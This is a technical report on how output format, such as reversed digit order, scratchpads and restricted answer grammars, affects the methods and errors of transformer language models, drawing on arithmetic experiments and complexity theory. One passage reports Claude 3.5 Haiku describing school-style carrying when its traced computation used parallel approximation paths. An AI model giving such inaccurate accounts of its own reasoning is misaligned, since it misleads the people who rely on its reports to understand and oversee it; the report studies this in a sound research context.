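# How output format shapes the algorithm a language model uses and the errors it makes

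## What an output format fixes in a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a digit. The output format is the set of rules for the order, layout and syntax of the text, apart from its content. People usually choose a format to suit the person or software that will read the output. Because the model writes in sequence, the format also determines how much work the model must finish before it writes each token, which affects the method it uses and the mistakes it is likely to make.

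In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on arithmetic in several formats. They illustrated two of them with the sum 128 + 367. In the plain format, the model writes the most significant digit first, giving 128+367=495. In the reversed format, it writes the least significant digit first, giving 128+367=594, where 594 stands for 495. The two lines carry the same information, but they differ in what the model must have worked out when it writes the first digit after the equals sign.

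In 128 + 367 = 495, the first digit written in the reversed format is 5, and 8 + 7 = 15 is enough to get it. In the plain format the first digit is 4, which is 1 + 3 provided that nothing carries over from the tens. Nothing does here, because 2 + 6 is 8 and the carry from the units raises it only to 9. But if 367 is changed to 377, the tens digits add up to 9, the carry from 8 + 7 raises that to 10, and the sum is 505. The first digit of a plain answer can therefore depend on the last digit of both numbers. Lee and colleagues state this contrast as two lemmas. An algorithm that writes the most significant digit first must have access to every digit of both numbers from the start, while one that writes the least significant digit first needs only two digits and a carry at each place.

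### Writing in sequence

An autoregressive model writes tokens in sequence, each conditioned only on the tokens before it. In symbols, the probability of a whole text x = (x₁, …, x_T) is a product with one factor per token:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any order of the tokens, whether the answer is written as 495 or 594. But the individual factors differ between formats. The format determines which function of the question the model has to compute to produce the first digit, and that function is much simpler in the reversed format than in the plain one.

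The transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) enforces the left-to-right dependence with a mask. In each layer's attention step, every position takes a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights computed from a score for each pair of positions. In the part of the network that generates text, the mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever a position would draw information from a later one, which makes the weight zero. Researchers call this causal attention. At each step, the network turns its final state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the input for the next step.

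A weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the network needs a separate signal, called the positional encoding, for each token's position. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on its position. A model that adds column by column uses this signal to pair up digits. In the string 128+367=, for example, it has to pair the third and seventh characters, which are the units digits.

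### A fixed budget for each token

Transformers in use commonly have a constant number of layers, according to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026). Such a model uses the same number of layers to produce a closing bracket as to produce the answer to a long problem. The decoder of the 2017 transformer had six layers, as did NanoGPT, the main model of Lee and colleagues, which had about 10.6 million parameters.

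The layers also limit how work passes from one position to the next. At a given layer, a position can use only what the layer below has produced at earlier positions. A result that first appears in the top layer at one position can therefore reach the bottom layer at the next position only if the model writes it as a token. Every layer can then build on it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state".

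Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked out how much written intermediate steps add to what a transformer can compute when its depth and the number of bits it calculates with are fixed. Without these steps, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. With T steps, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can compute whatever a circuit of T gates can compute. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input length, the transformer still cannot solve problems outside AC⁰.

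They also trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, including composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Models that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

These theorems concern which functions some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow, not which setting training will find. They also do not explain the sum above. A shallow circuit can add two numbers by working out all the carries in parallel, so the AC⁰ limit does not rule out addition in the plain format. More likely, the plain format is a handicap because it makes the function hard to learn from examples.

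The idea of a fixed budget needs two qualifications. The first concerns models that reuse their layers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open-weight model that runs its middle layers three times for every token, and *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai that runs them twice. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which one written token sums up many consecutive steps of reasoning, with the rest held in the network's internal state. The number of visible tokens no longer measures the serial work behind them. But ordinary training does not supervise those hidden steps, so they may be hard to learn. Running the layers three times for every token also enlarges the budget but leaves it fixed.

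A model that writes one token at a time can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words were active internally before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it ended the line with "green". However, a model cannot use text it has not yet written or take back a token that later ones already depend on.

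### What "the algorithm a model uses" means

Two models may both answer an addition problem with 495 but use different methods. One might add column by column, while another might estimate the size of the sum and work out the last digit separately. In this report, "the algorithm a model uses" means the intermediate quantities that the model computes and causally relies on to produce its output. The definition requires causal reliance because a network can contain a quantity that doesn't affect its output.

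Researchers look for such quantities with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a quantity, such as a carry, from a model's internal activations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not whether the model uses it, because the probe is trained separately from the model. Probes can even succeed on networks with random weights.

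*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows in an arithmetic experiment that what a model represents can differ greatly from what it computes. Darade and Thorat trained ten-layer transformers to give the digit at a requested position D of a number N in base B. The textbook formula divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder modulo B. The models were right on 99.83 per cent of held-out cases, and probes at the token for D recovered the power and the quotient almost perfectly, but these results do not establish that the models followed the formula.

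While a model worked on one prompt, the researchers then replaced what its answer positions read from the D token with the corresponding signals from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The quotient was readable at that token, but the answer positions used only D from it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar result in a model that matches brackets, where probes could read three quantities but the model relied on only one.

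A fuller account of an algorithm identifies its circuit, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the flow of information between them. They caution that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour over several tokens remains hard to summarise. This limitation applies directly to output formats that take several tokens to produce.

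A model's description of how it reached an answer is weak evidence of the method it used. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead described carrying the 1.

### Four choices in every format

An output format combines four choices, though whoever writes the format may make some of them without noticing.

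| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the output | Which part the model writes first | 495 or 594; a verdict before or after its grounds |
| Marking and grouping of positions | How the layout separates, pads, labels or bundles tokens | 0495; 4 9 5; a dollar sign at each end of the sum |
| Room for reasoning | What the model may write before the answer | A scratchpad with the digit and carry for each column |
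| Syntax | Which characters and structures are legal | A JSON object with named fields |

Order determines which earlier results the model can use as input at each point. Marking affects how easily the model can find the right input. Room for reasoning adds tokens, and therefore computation, and can let the model write down a quantity that would otherwise stay hidden. In the reversed format, for example, the model never writes the carry and has to recover it when it reaches the next column. A scratchpad (intermediate steps written out before the final answer) can include the carry as a token. Syntax restricts which tokens may come next, and some systems enforce it with constrained decoding, software that blocks every token that would break the rules.

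The choices are hard to vary one by one. A JSON template that puts the "answer" field above the "explanation" field fixes order as well as syntax. Even a controlled study can change two choices at once. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign at both ends of each reversed example but used none in their plain baseline. They had noticed earlier that padding numbers with zeros to a fixed length improved results in both formats, and that a single symbol could have the same effect. Comparing two named formats therefore doesn't necessarily isolate the effect of order.

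### Formats in training and formats at use

An output format can affect a language model during training or during use. The format of the training examples changes the model's weights and therefore the function it learns. A format imposed on a trained model leaves the weights unchanged but changes what the model can compute before it gives an answer.

The training route has the longer history. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, to translate English into French. Reversing the word order of the English sentences but not the French ones raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. The researchers had no complete explanation, but they suspected that the reversal made it easier for training to get started by bringing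 the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation. This changed the input rather than the output, but it showed that rearranging a sequence without adding content could alter what a network learned.

In *Order Matters*, Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur (2015) extended the point to outputs by training networks to write the grammatical tree of a sentence as a sequence. Writing the tree depth first, finishing each branch before starting the next, gave an F1 accuracy score of 89.5 per cent, compared with 81.5 for writing it breadth first, level by level. In a cleaner test, they built artificial data in which one variable influenced all the others, and trained networks to predict that variable either first or last. Putting it first made learning easier, except when there were 20,000 training examples or the variables were almost deterministic, in which case the network learned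 either order. This exception suggests that order mainly affected how easily the network learned, since enough data could make up for a bad order. Lee and colleagues later tested digit order in transformers. NanoGPT learned three-digit addition almost perfectly in the reversed format but levelled off a little above 85 per cent in the plain one.

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts on the same trained models, one asking for the reasoning before the answer and one asking for the answer first. With the answer first, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, fell by up to 67 per cent in relative terms. The accuracy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct fell by at most 14 per cent. LLaDA is a masked diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in positions in any order over many steps. It could therefore place the answer before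 the reasoning but fill it in late, so Qwen's loss of accuracy plausibly came from having to generate the answer first. The two models also differ in their training, so some doubt remains about how much of the gap is due to generation order alone.

Evidence about training a model on a format does not carry over to prompting a model for that format, or vice versa. A format that makes a task easier to learn from scratch may be unfamiliar to a model that learned the task in another format, and a prompt that asks for reversed digits does not give the model the method it would have learned by training on them. Retraining does not always solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues, whose experiments included fine-tuning GPT-2 and GPT-3, found that training on reversed sums could lower the accuracy of a model that had first learned from sums in the usual order.

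## Working out what each output position must compute

Anyone comparing two formats can start on paper, without running a model, by listing the output tokens in the order the model will write them. The next step is to note beside each token which parts of the question it depends on and which intermediate results the model can read from text it has already written. The network must do the remaining work internally before it writes that token. Addition is a good first exercise because its dependencies are exact.

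### Adding in both orders

Number the columns from the right, with 0 for the units. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i, cᵢ the carry that enters the column, and sᵢ the digit of the answer. With c₀ = 0, the school method is:

sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, give this recursion for any number of operands. Their example is 147 + 255 = 402. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

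| Order | Digit | Input digits it depends on | Help from earlier output | Work left for the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, first | 2 | 7, 5 | None | 7 + 5 |
| Reversed, second | 0 | 4, 5, 7, 5 | The 2 shows that the units carried | 4 + 5 + 1 |
| Reversed, third | 4 | All six | The 0 shows that the tens carried | 1 + 2 + 1 |
| Plain, first | 4 | All six | None | Both carries, then 1 + 2 + 1 |
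| Plain, second | 0 | 4, 5, 7, 5 | The 4 shows that the tens carried | 4 + 5 is only 9, so the units must have carried too |
| Plain, third | 2 | 7, 5 | None needed | 7 + 5 |

The hundreds digit depends on all six input digits whether the answer is written forwards or in reverse. Reversal moves it to the end, where the model needs only the hundreds column and the carry from the tens column. The carry isn't written down, but the model can recover it because a column has carried exactly when its answer digit is smaller than the sum of its two input digits. In the tens column, 0 is smaller than 4 + 5, so there was a carry. An answer digit of 9 would have meant no carry.

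The table illustrates the two lemmas of Lee and colleagues. Lemma 1 is that writing the most significant digit first requires access to every digit from the start, as in the first plain row. Lemma 2 is that two digits and a carry are enough at each place in the reversed order, which follows from the school method of addition. Lemma 2 guarantees that an algorithm using only those inputs exists, but not that a model trained on reversed sums will use it.

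The list needs an entry for each token, and a token can contain several digits. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Baeumel and colleagues tested, writes 402 as one token, so it has to finish the entire sum at a single position.

### How far carries travel

Lemma 1 describes the worst case. In most sums, the first digit does not depend on the last column, because some column in between produces the same carry whether or not it receives one. A column's effect on an incoming carry depends only on the sum of its two digits.

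| Sum of the two digits | Effect | Share of the 100 digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Creates a carry, whether or not one comes in | 45 |
| 9 | Passes on a carry if one comes in | 10 |
| 8 or less | Stops any carry that comes in | 45 |

The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not sum to 9. If that sum is 10 or more, there is a carry. If it is 8 or less, or if no such column exists, there is none. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the carry into the hundreds column depends on the units digits, which sum to 12 and therefore produce a carry.

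For digits drawn uniformly and independently, the chance of a long search is easy to derive. The units column creates a carry with probability 0.45. To cross the next column, the carry needs a sum of exactly 9 there, which has probability 0.1, and the same holds for every column after that. The probability that a carry from the units crosses m further columns is therefore:

P(m) = 0.45 × 0.1ᵐ

This gives 4.5 per cent for one column, 0.45 per cent for two and 4.5 in a million for five.

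A model can therefore score well with a shortcut. Suppose it works out the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum from the hundreds and tens columns alone, and assumes no carry when the tens digits add up to 9. It gets the hundreds digit wrong only when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, which happens in 4.5 per cent of random sums. In longer numbers, looking one more column to the right cuts the error rate roughly tenfold. Because these errors are so rare, training on random sums does little to push a model beyond the shortcut, and testing on random sums does little to reveal it. Baeumel and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B make errors much like those of a rule that looks ahead one column.

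Deliberate sampling can correct the imbalance, but it has to control the length of carry chains. Lee and colleagues noticed that random three-digit sums have one or two carries more often than none or three. They built training sets of 10,000 sums with about 2,500 for each number of carries, and accuracy was higher than with random sampling. But a sum can have many carries without a long chain. In 777 + 777, each column produces a carry without needing one from the column to its right. If digits are otherwise uniform, only about 3 per cent of three-carry sums contain a carry that starts in the units and crosses both of the other columns.

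The analysis also changes with the task. When a model adds four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, and the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one for nine of the 37 possible column sums, compared with one of 19 when it adds two numbers.

### Many inputs or many steps

A token can be hard to compute because it depends on many inputs, or because it takes many steps that each need the previous step's result. The first digit of a plain sum depends on many inputs but does not need many steps, because the search for the nearest column whose digits do not sum to 9 can run on all columns at once.

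Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that this also holds for transformers that write sums in the plain order. If the precision of the model's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer of fixed depth and width can add two numbers of any length. With constant precision, fixed depth is still enough if the width can grow with the square of the number of digits. So Lemma 1 does not imply that plain addition needs a deeper network or written steps.

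A word problem can be different. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 30 pupils and divides the rest equally among 6 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? The natural solution has four operations:

- 12 × 24 = 288
- 5 × 30 = 150
- 288 − 150 = 138
- 138 ÷ 6 = 23

The two multiplications can be done in parallel, but the subtraction needs both of their results, and the division needs the result of the subtraction. If the format is a JSON object whose first field is the answer, the model must complete all four operations before it writes the first token of "23", so an explanation in a later field can't help it compute the answer. If the steps come first, each new number depends on at most two numbers that are already in the text.

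Four operations may well fit inside a model with dozens of layers, but problems can grow while the number of layers stays fixed. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, for any fixed depth, no transformer of polynomial width can answer directly once problems exceed a certain size. If the model writes out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for expressions and four for equations, whatever the size of the problem. In experiments on these tasks and two dynamic programming tasks, small transformers that answered directly mostly stayed below 60 per cent accuracy, while those trained on written solutions learned the tasks and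 handled longer inputs.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites similar, though old, evidence from a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. In a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, the model scored 20.6 per cent after fine-tuning on solutions with steps and 5.2 per cent after fine-tuning to answer without them. The written steps also gave the model more to learn from in each example, so the gap does not measure the effect of extra computation alone.

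Li and colleagues separated these two effects in small transformers. In one condition, the model wrote the partial results and could read them back. In another, it was trained to predict the same partial results but could not use them as input, so it had the same extra information to learn from without the extra serial computation. On the serial tasks mentioned earlier, models that wrote the steps still did better, by a wide margin when the models were shallow. On addition modulo 7, which a shallow circuit can do in parallel, shallow models did well at moderate lengths without writing the steps.

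### When the grammar allows only finitely many outputs

A strict output format can leave a model no room for intermediate steps. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about models whose output grammar allows only a finite set of strings, such as "yes" and "no". The theorem also assumes that the model has a fixed number of layers, that its internal precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, and that its decoding is deterministic.

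Under these assumptions, everything the model can compute lies in TC⁰. This class extends AC⁰, the constant-depth circuits described earlier, with gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. The proof is short:

1. A finite list has a longest string, so the model writes at most N tokens, however long the question is.
2. An earlier theorem shows that a circuit of some constant depth C can simulate the writing of one token.
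3. Constrained decoding only multiplies the model's scores by a fixed list of zeros and ones, which keeps the depth constant.
4. Stacking N such circuits gives a depth of N × C, which does not grow with the question.

Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a directed graph with two marked points, where the model must answer 1 if a path leads from the first point to the second and 0 if not. Complexity theorists widely believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth model can answer every such question when the format permits only the one-token answer. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer, then for any step-by-step procedure that halts in a polynomial number of steps, some fixed-depth model can carry it out and still end with a valid answer. The proof builds a special model for each procedure, so it does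 not show that an existing model regains an ability when its grammar is loosened.

The theorem leaves open the case of grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as one for a JSON object with a free-text explanation after the answer. A more general lemma in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times amounts to a constant-depth circuit, even if it samples tokens at random. This lemma covers the answer itself if it always comes a fixed number of tokens after the question, whatever the format allows afterwards.

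In the same work, He and colleagues proved that replacing the written reasoning with filler text or a restatement of the question limits accuracy to what a constant-depth circuit could reach. Braces, field names and other fixed syntax that a format places before the answer are filler in this sense, because they add tokens that hold no intermediate results.

In practice, the size of N matters more than whether it is finite. A choice among five labels may leave the model one or two tokens. A text field limited to 500 tokens also has finitely many possible contents, but it gives the model hundreds of passes through its layers, which is more than many real problems need.

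### How much computation written steps add

Li and colleagues prove that T written steps can match a circuit of T gates by letting each token hold the output of one gate. At each step, the model looks up the next gate's two inputs, computes the output and writes it down.

A very short chain of steps adds little computational power, because a circuit could try every possible chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. If each step has two options, T steps give 2ᵀ chains, which is polynomial in the input length if T grows only logarithmically.

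*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that, under idealised assumptions about attention and normalisation, a transformer can recognise every regular language if the number of chain-of-thought steps grows in proportion to the input length. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one pass. With a polynomial number of steps, under the same assumptions, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they otherwise could not.

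Other results show the minimum number of steps a task requires. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports that parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), multiplication and finding a median all need a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. These bounds hold for transformers with unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads from a single position, but not for every transformer. The 2024 work on numerical precision showed that a fixed-depth model with ordinary attention, logarithmic precision and enough width can multiply without any written steps. It is worth checking which idealised model a bound assumes before using it to choose a format.

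### What the proofs leave open

Most of the impossibility results also depend on conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A 2024 result by Chen and colleagues relates the number of steps more directly to the number of layers. As *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) summarises it, composing more steps than the model has layers is exponentially harder for a transformer, and writing the steps out can make the task exponentially easier.

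A more practical limit is that training may not find the weights that a theorem shows to exist, as with plain addition. This can happen even when the model writes out its steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which the model must follow a chain of links. Assuming a standard conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the task in one step. A single-layer transformer can solve it by writing the steps, but reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leads to this solution only with the right training data.

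The proofs also concern the hardest inputs, which may be rare. He and colleagues call a task "inherently serial" if no constant-depth circuit gets every input right, though such a circuit may still fail on only a vanishingly small share of them. They call a task "average-case serial" if every such circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs, and "maximally serial" if none does meaningfully better than guessing. An answer-first format could therefore reach nearly full accuracy on an inherently serial task if the inputs that need many steps are rare.

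Researchers tested the extreme case by training small transformers to multiply lists of permutations of five objects. Models trained to write the running product solved lists of every length from 8 to 128, but fell to chance accuracy when the researchers erased it. Models trained without it succeeded only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones.

The researchers then erased the reasoning of open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop shows that these models relied on their written reasoning, but not how many of the problems required it, because nobody knows how well a constant-depth circuit could do on these problems, and models trained to reason in writing may do badly without it even on problems that don't require it.

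## Choosing the order in which digits are written

In theory, the reversed format should make addition easier to learn, but only training can show how much easier. Researchers have tested this mostly on transformers small enough to train from scratch many times.

### How many examples reversal saves

Most later work starts from an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They trained NanoGPT to add two numbers of up to three digits, treating every character as a token. The training set of 10,000 sums held all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, and the test set held 10,000 other random sums. The model reached 87.18 per cent accuracy in the plain format and 99.97 per cent in the reversed one. In the reversed format, accuracy was low with small training sets and rose sharply at around 2,500 examples.

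To explain the sharp rise, they compared learning to add with filling in a square table whose entry in row i and column j is i + j. The table has n² entries, but each is the sum of a row value and a column value (the table is a matrix of rank 2), so a number of known entries roughly proportional to n is enough to work out the rest. Algorithms that complete such tables also succeed abruptly once they have enough entries. For two-digit addition, one of these algorithms and NanoGPT both began to add almost perfectly at about 1,500 examples. However, the algorithm cannot fill a row that has no known entries, whereas NanoGPT could add numbers left out of its training data. With 500 numbers withheld, the reversed-format model still scored 99.99 per cent.

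Scratchpads further reduce the number of training examples needed. With a simplified scratchpad, the model writes the digit and carry for each column, starting from the units, and then gives the answer in the usual order. This format reached full accuracy with about 2,000 examples, less than half of what the reversed format needed. A detailed scratchpad, which also writes out the sum for each column, needed about 1,000. But longer examples take more compute to process. An average example has 15 tokens in the reversed format and 281 in the detailed scratchpad, so 5,000 reversed examples contain 75,000 tokens and 1,000 detailed ones contain 281,000. After training, the model writes 6 tokens for a reversed answer, 41 with the simplified scratchpad and 258 with the detailed one.

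Most of the almost 13-point accuracy gap between the plain and reversed formats came from the dollar signs around the reversed examples. When Lee and colleagues added dollar signs to the plain format, its accuracy rose from 88.17 to 97.76 per cent. The reversed format was still more accurate and needed fewer examples when both formats had dollar signs.

As the maximum length of the sums increased from five digits to seven and then ten, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the number needed for the reversed format and the scratchpads stayed roughly the same.

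### What reversal costs

Software can turn reversed digits round again at almost no cost. A more serious problem arises when a model has already learned the usual order. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, on 1,000 examples in each format, with spaces between the digits to keep the tokens consistent. The largest, Davinci, scored as follows:

| Task | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
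|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Subtraction | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |

Reversing the digits improved addition but hurt subtraction, and the two smaller models showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that subtraction suffered because GPT-3 had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. That cannot be the whole explanation, since addition should then have suffered too.

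In subtraction, unlike in addition, the first digit of a reversed answer can depend on the leading digits of both numbers. For example, in 128 − 367 = −239, the answer ends in 9, although 8 − 7 is 1, because the second number is larger. This may have made reversed subtraction harder for GPT-3, but NanoGPT, trained from scratch, still did better on reversed subtraction than on plain subtraction.

Reversal can also make a gap in the training data more harmful. Lee and colleagues withheld the digit 5 from one place in the numbers to be added, then tested the model on sums with a 5 in that place. When the gap was in the tens or hundreds, the reversed format did better than the plain one. When it was in the units, accuracy on those sums fell to 66 per cent in the reversed format and 76.7 per cent in the plain format. Over all test sums, the reversed format was still more accurate, at 93.31 per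 cent compared with 85.05 per cent.

A likely reason is that a reversed answer begins with the units digit, so the model has no earlier digits to guide it. If it gets the units digit wrong, it may then infer the wrong carry for the next column. In the plain format, the model writes the units digit last, when the digits it has already written make some values less likely.

### Earlier digits as clues

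*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) suggests why the plain format may be hard to learn. Language models are ordinarily trained with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each answer token after seeing the correct tokens before it. The model can use those tokens to predict the rest of the answer without solving the problem. The paper calls this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

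The cheat also makes the start of the answer harder to learn. Once the model can predict the later tokens from the clues, it learns little about the problem from them. It then has to learn to predict the first token, for which it has no clue, using only the training signal from that token.

They demonstrated this with star-shaped graphs, in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The model is given a list of the edges and has to write the path from the centre to a specified goal. Only the first step requires a choice, because every later node has a single edge leading onward. They trained a 12-layer transformer, GPT-2 Large (2019) and Mamba (2023), a recurrent model, on 200,000 graphs. All three did no better than picking a path at random, with about 49 per cent accuracy on graphs with two paths and 20 per cent on graphs with five. When the researchers started a model on a random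 path, it almost always followed that path to the end, whether or not the goal was there. When they reversed the answer so that it began at the goal, every model was more than 96 per cent accurate on graphs with up to ten paths.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but removes the clues. Both in training and in use, the model sees a row of identical dummy tokens where the correct answer would normally be, so it has to predict every answer token from the question alone. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved four of the six types of graph with 97.8 to 99.9 per cent accuracy, but failed completely on the other two, which had the longest paths or the most paths. The two models trained from scratch failed on nearly all six types, probably because the task is hard to learn without clues. In one successful run, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then those closer to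 the centre, although it wrote the path from the centre to the goal.

A 12-layer transformer learned three-digit addition fastest from reversed answers, slightly more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest from plain answers with teacher forcing. Teacherless training, which removes the clues, thus gave much of the benefit of reversal without changing the digit order. Bachmann and Nagarajan admit that the clue is harder to identify here than in the graphs. It may be the information a leading digit gives about the next one. For example, if two random one-digit numbers add up to 10 or more, the units digit of their sum is 0 one time in five and never 9.

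A test by Lee and colleagues supports the idea that models rely on such clues. They replaced the first two digits of a plain answer with random wrong ones and let NanoGPT write the units digit. That digit depends only on the two units digits in the question, yet the model got it right in 49.88 per cent of cases. When they changed only the tens digit, by 1, it was right in 99.85 per cent. Random digits are unlike anything the model saw in training, which may explain part of the drop.

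### Which digits a model learns first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained a NanoGPT of the same size on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and tracked the error rate of each digit during training. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whether it wrote the answer as 1740 or as 0471. This is the opposite of the order people use when adding at school, which the reversed format might be expected to teach. The model also converged faster in the plain format.

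The order of learning stayed the same with other shufflings of the answer digits, with the digits in the question reversed, with sums of two numbers, and with models of 20 and 100 million parameters. It also held for Pythia-1B, a pretrained model from 2023, when fine-tuned on plain sums. With two other positional encodings, a reversed-format model learned the upper three digits but had not learned the units after more than two million training steps. The one exception was a variant that let attention run in both directions over the text so far, in which the units overtook the tens late in training.

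Scratchpads sped up training but did not make the model learn the digits in the order taught in school. Training took about 60,000 steps without a scratchpad, about 10,000 when the model wrote out the four numbers split by place value, and about 1,000 when it also wrote the total for each place. With both scratchpad formats, the model still learned the thousands digit first.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

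I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is zero when X and Y are independent. When four random numbers are added, the thousands digit of the answer shares information with each hundreds digit in the question, because a larger hundreds digit makes a larger total more likely. The lower answer digits share no information with any single input digit. If one of the numbers ends in 7, for instance, the last digit of the sum is still equally likely to be any digit, because the other three numbers are random.

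A single input digit becomes informative about the answer digit once the model has some information about the carries. For example, if a column produces no carry and one of its four digits is 9, the other three must be 0 and the answer digit must be 9.

On this account, the model first learns the thousands digit from its direct correlations with the question. The thousands digit is also the carry out of the hundreds column, so learning it makes the hundreds digit easier to learn, and so on down to the units. Each of these correlations appeared in the model's predictions just as its training loss dropped, which fits the account but does not prove it.

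In one experiment, the researchers therefore replaced the thousands digit of every reversed answer in the training data with a random digit from 0 to 3. The error rate for each of the lower digits stayed at about 90 per cent, the level of random guessing, for hundreds of thousands of steps. To check whether the noisy labels were the cause, they then kept the correct answers but left the thousands digit out of the loss. The error rate for the lower digits was still about 90 per cent after 800,000 steps.

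This is strong evidence because the model writes the thousands digit last in the reversed format, so it cannot use that digit to predict the others. Learning to predict the thousands digit must therefore have helped by changing the model's weights. Randomizing the lower digits did less damage. The reversed-format model learned the tens imperfectly and the units not at all when the hundreds digits were random, but it learned all the other digits when the tens or units were random. In the plain format, the model still learned the tens and units when the hundreds digits were random, but about five times more slowly.

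Multiplication fits the same account. When NanoGPT multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a one-digit number, it learned the digits of the product from both ends at once, in either format. The last digit of a product, unlike that of a sum, shares information with single input digits. For example, the product is even if either factor is even.

These results limit how far the star graphs can explain addition. A model that has not solved a star graph can only guess the first step, whereas a rough estimate usually gives the correct leading digit of a sum. Even in the reversed format, wrong answers clustered around the correct total, and the cluster narrowed during training.

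### Why the experiments disagree about speed

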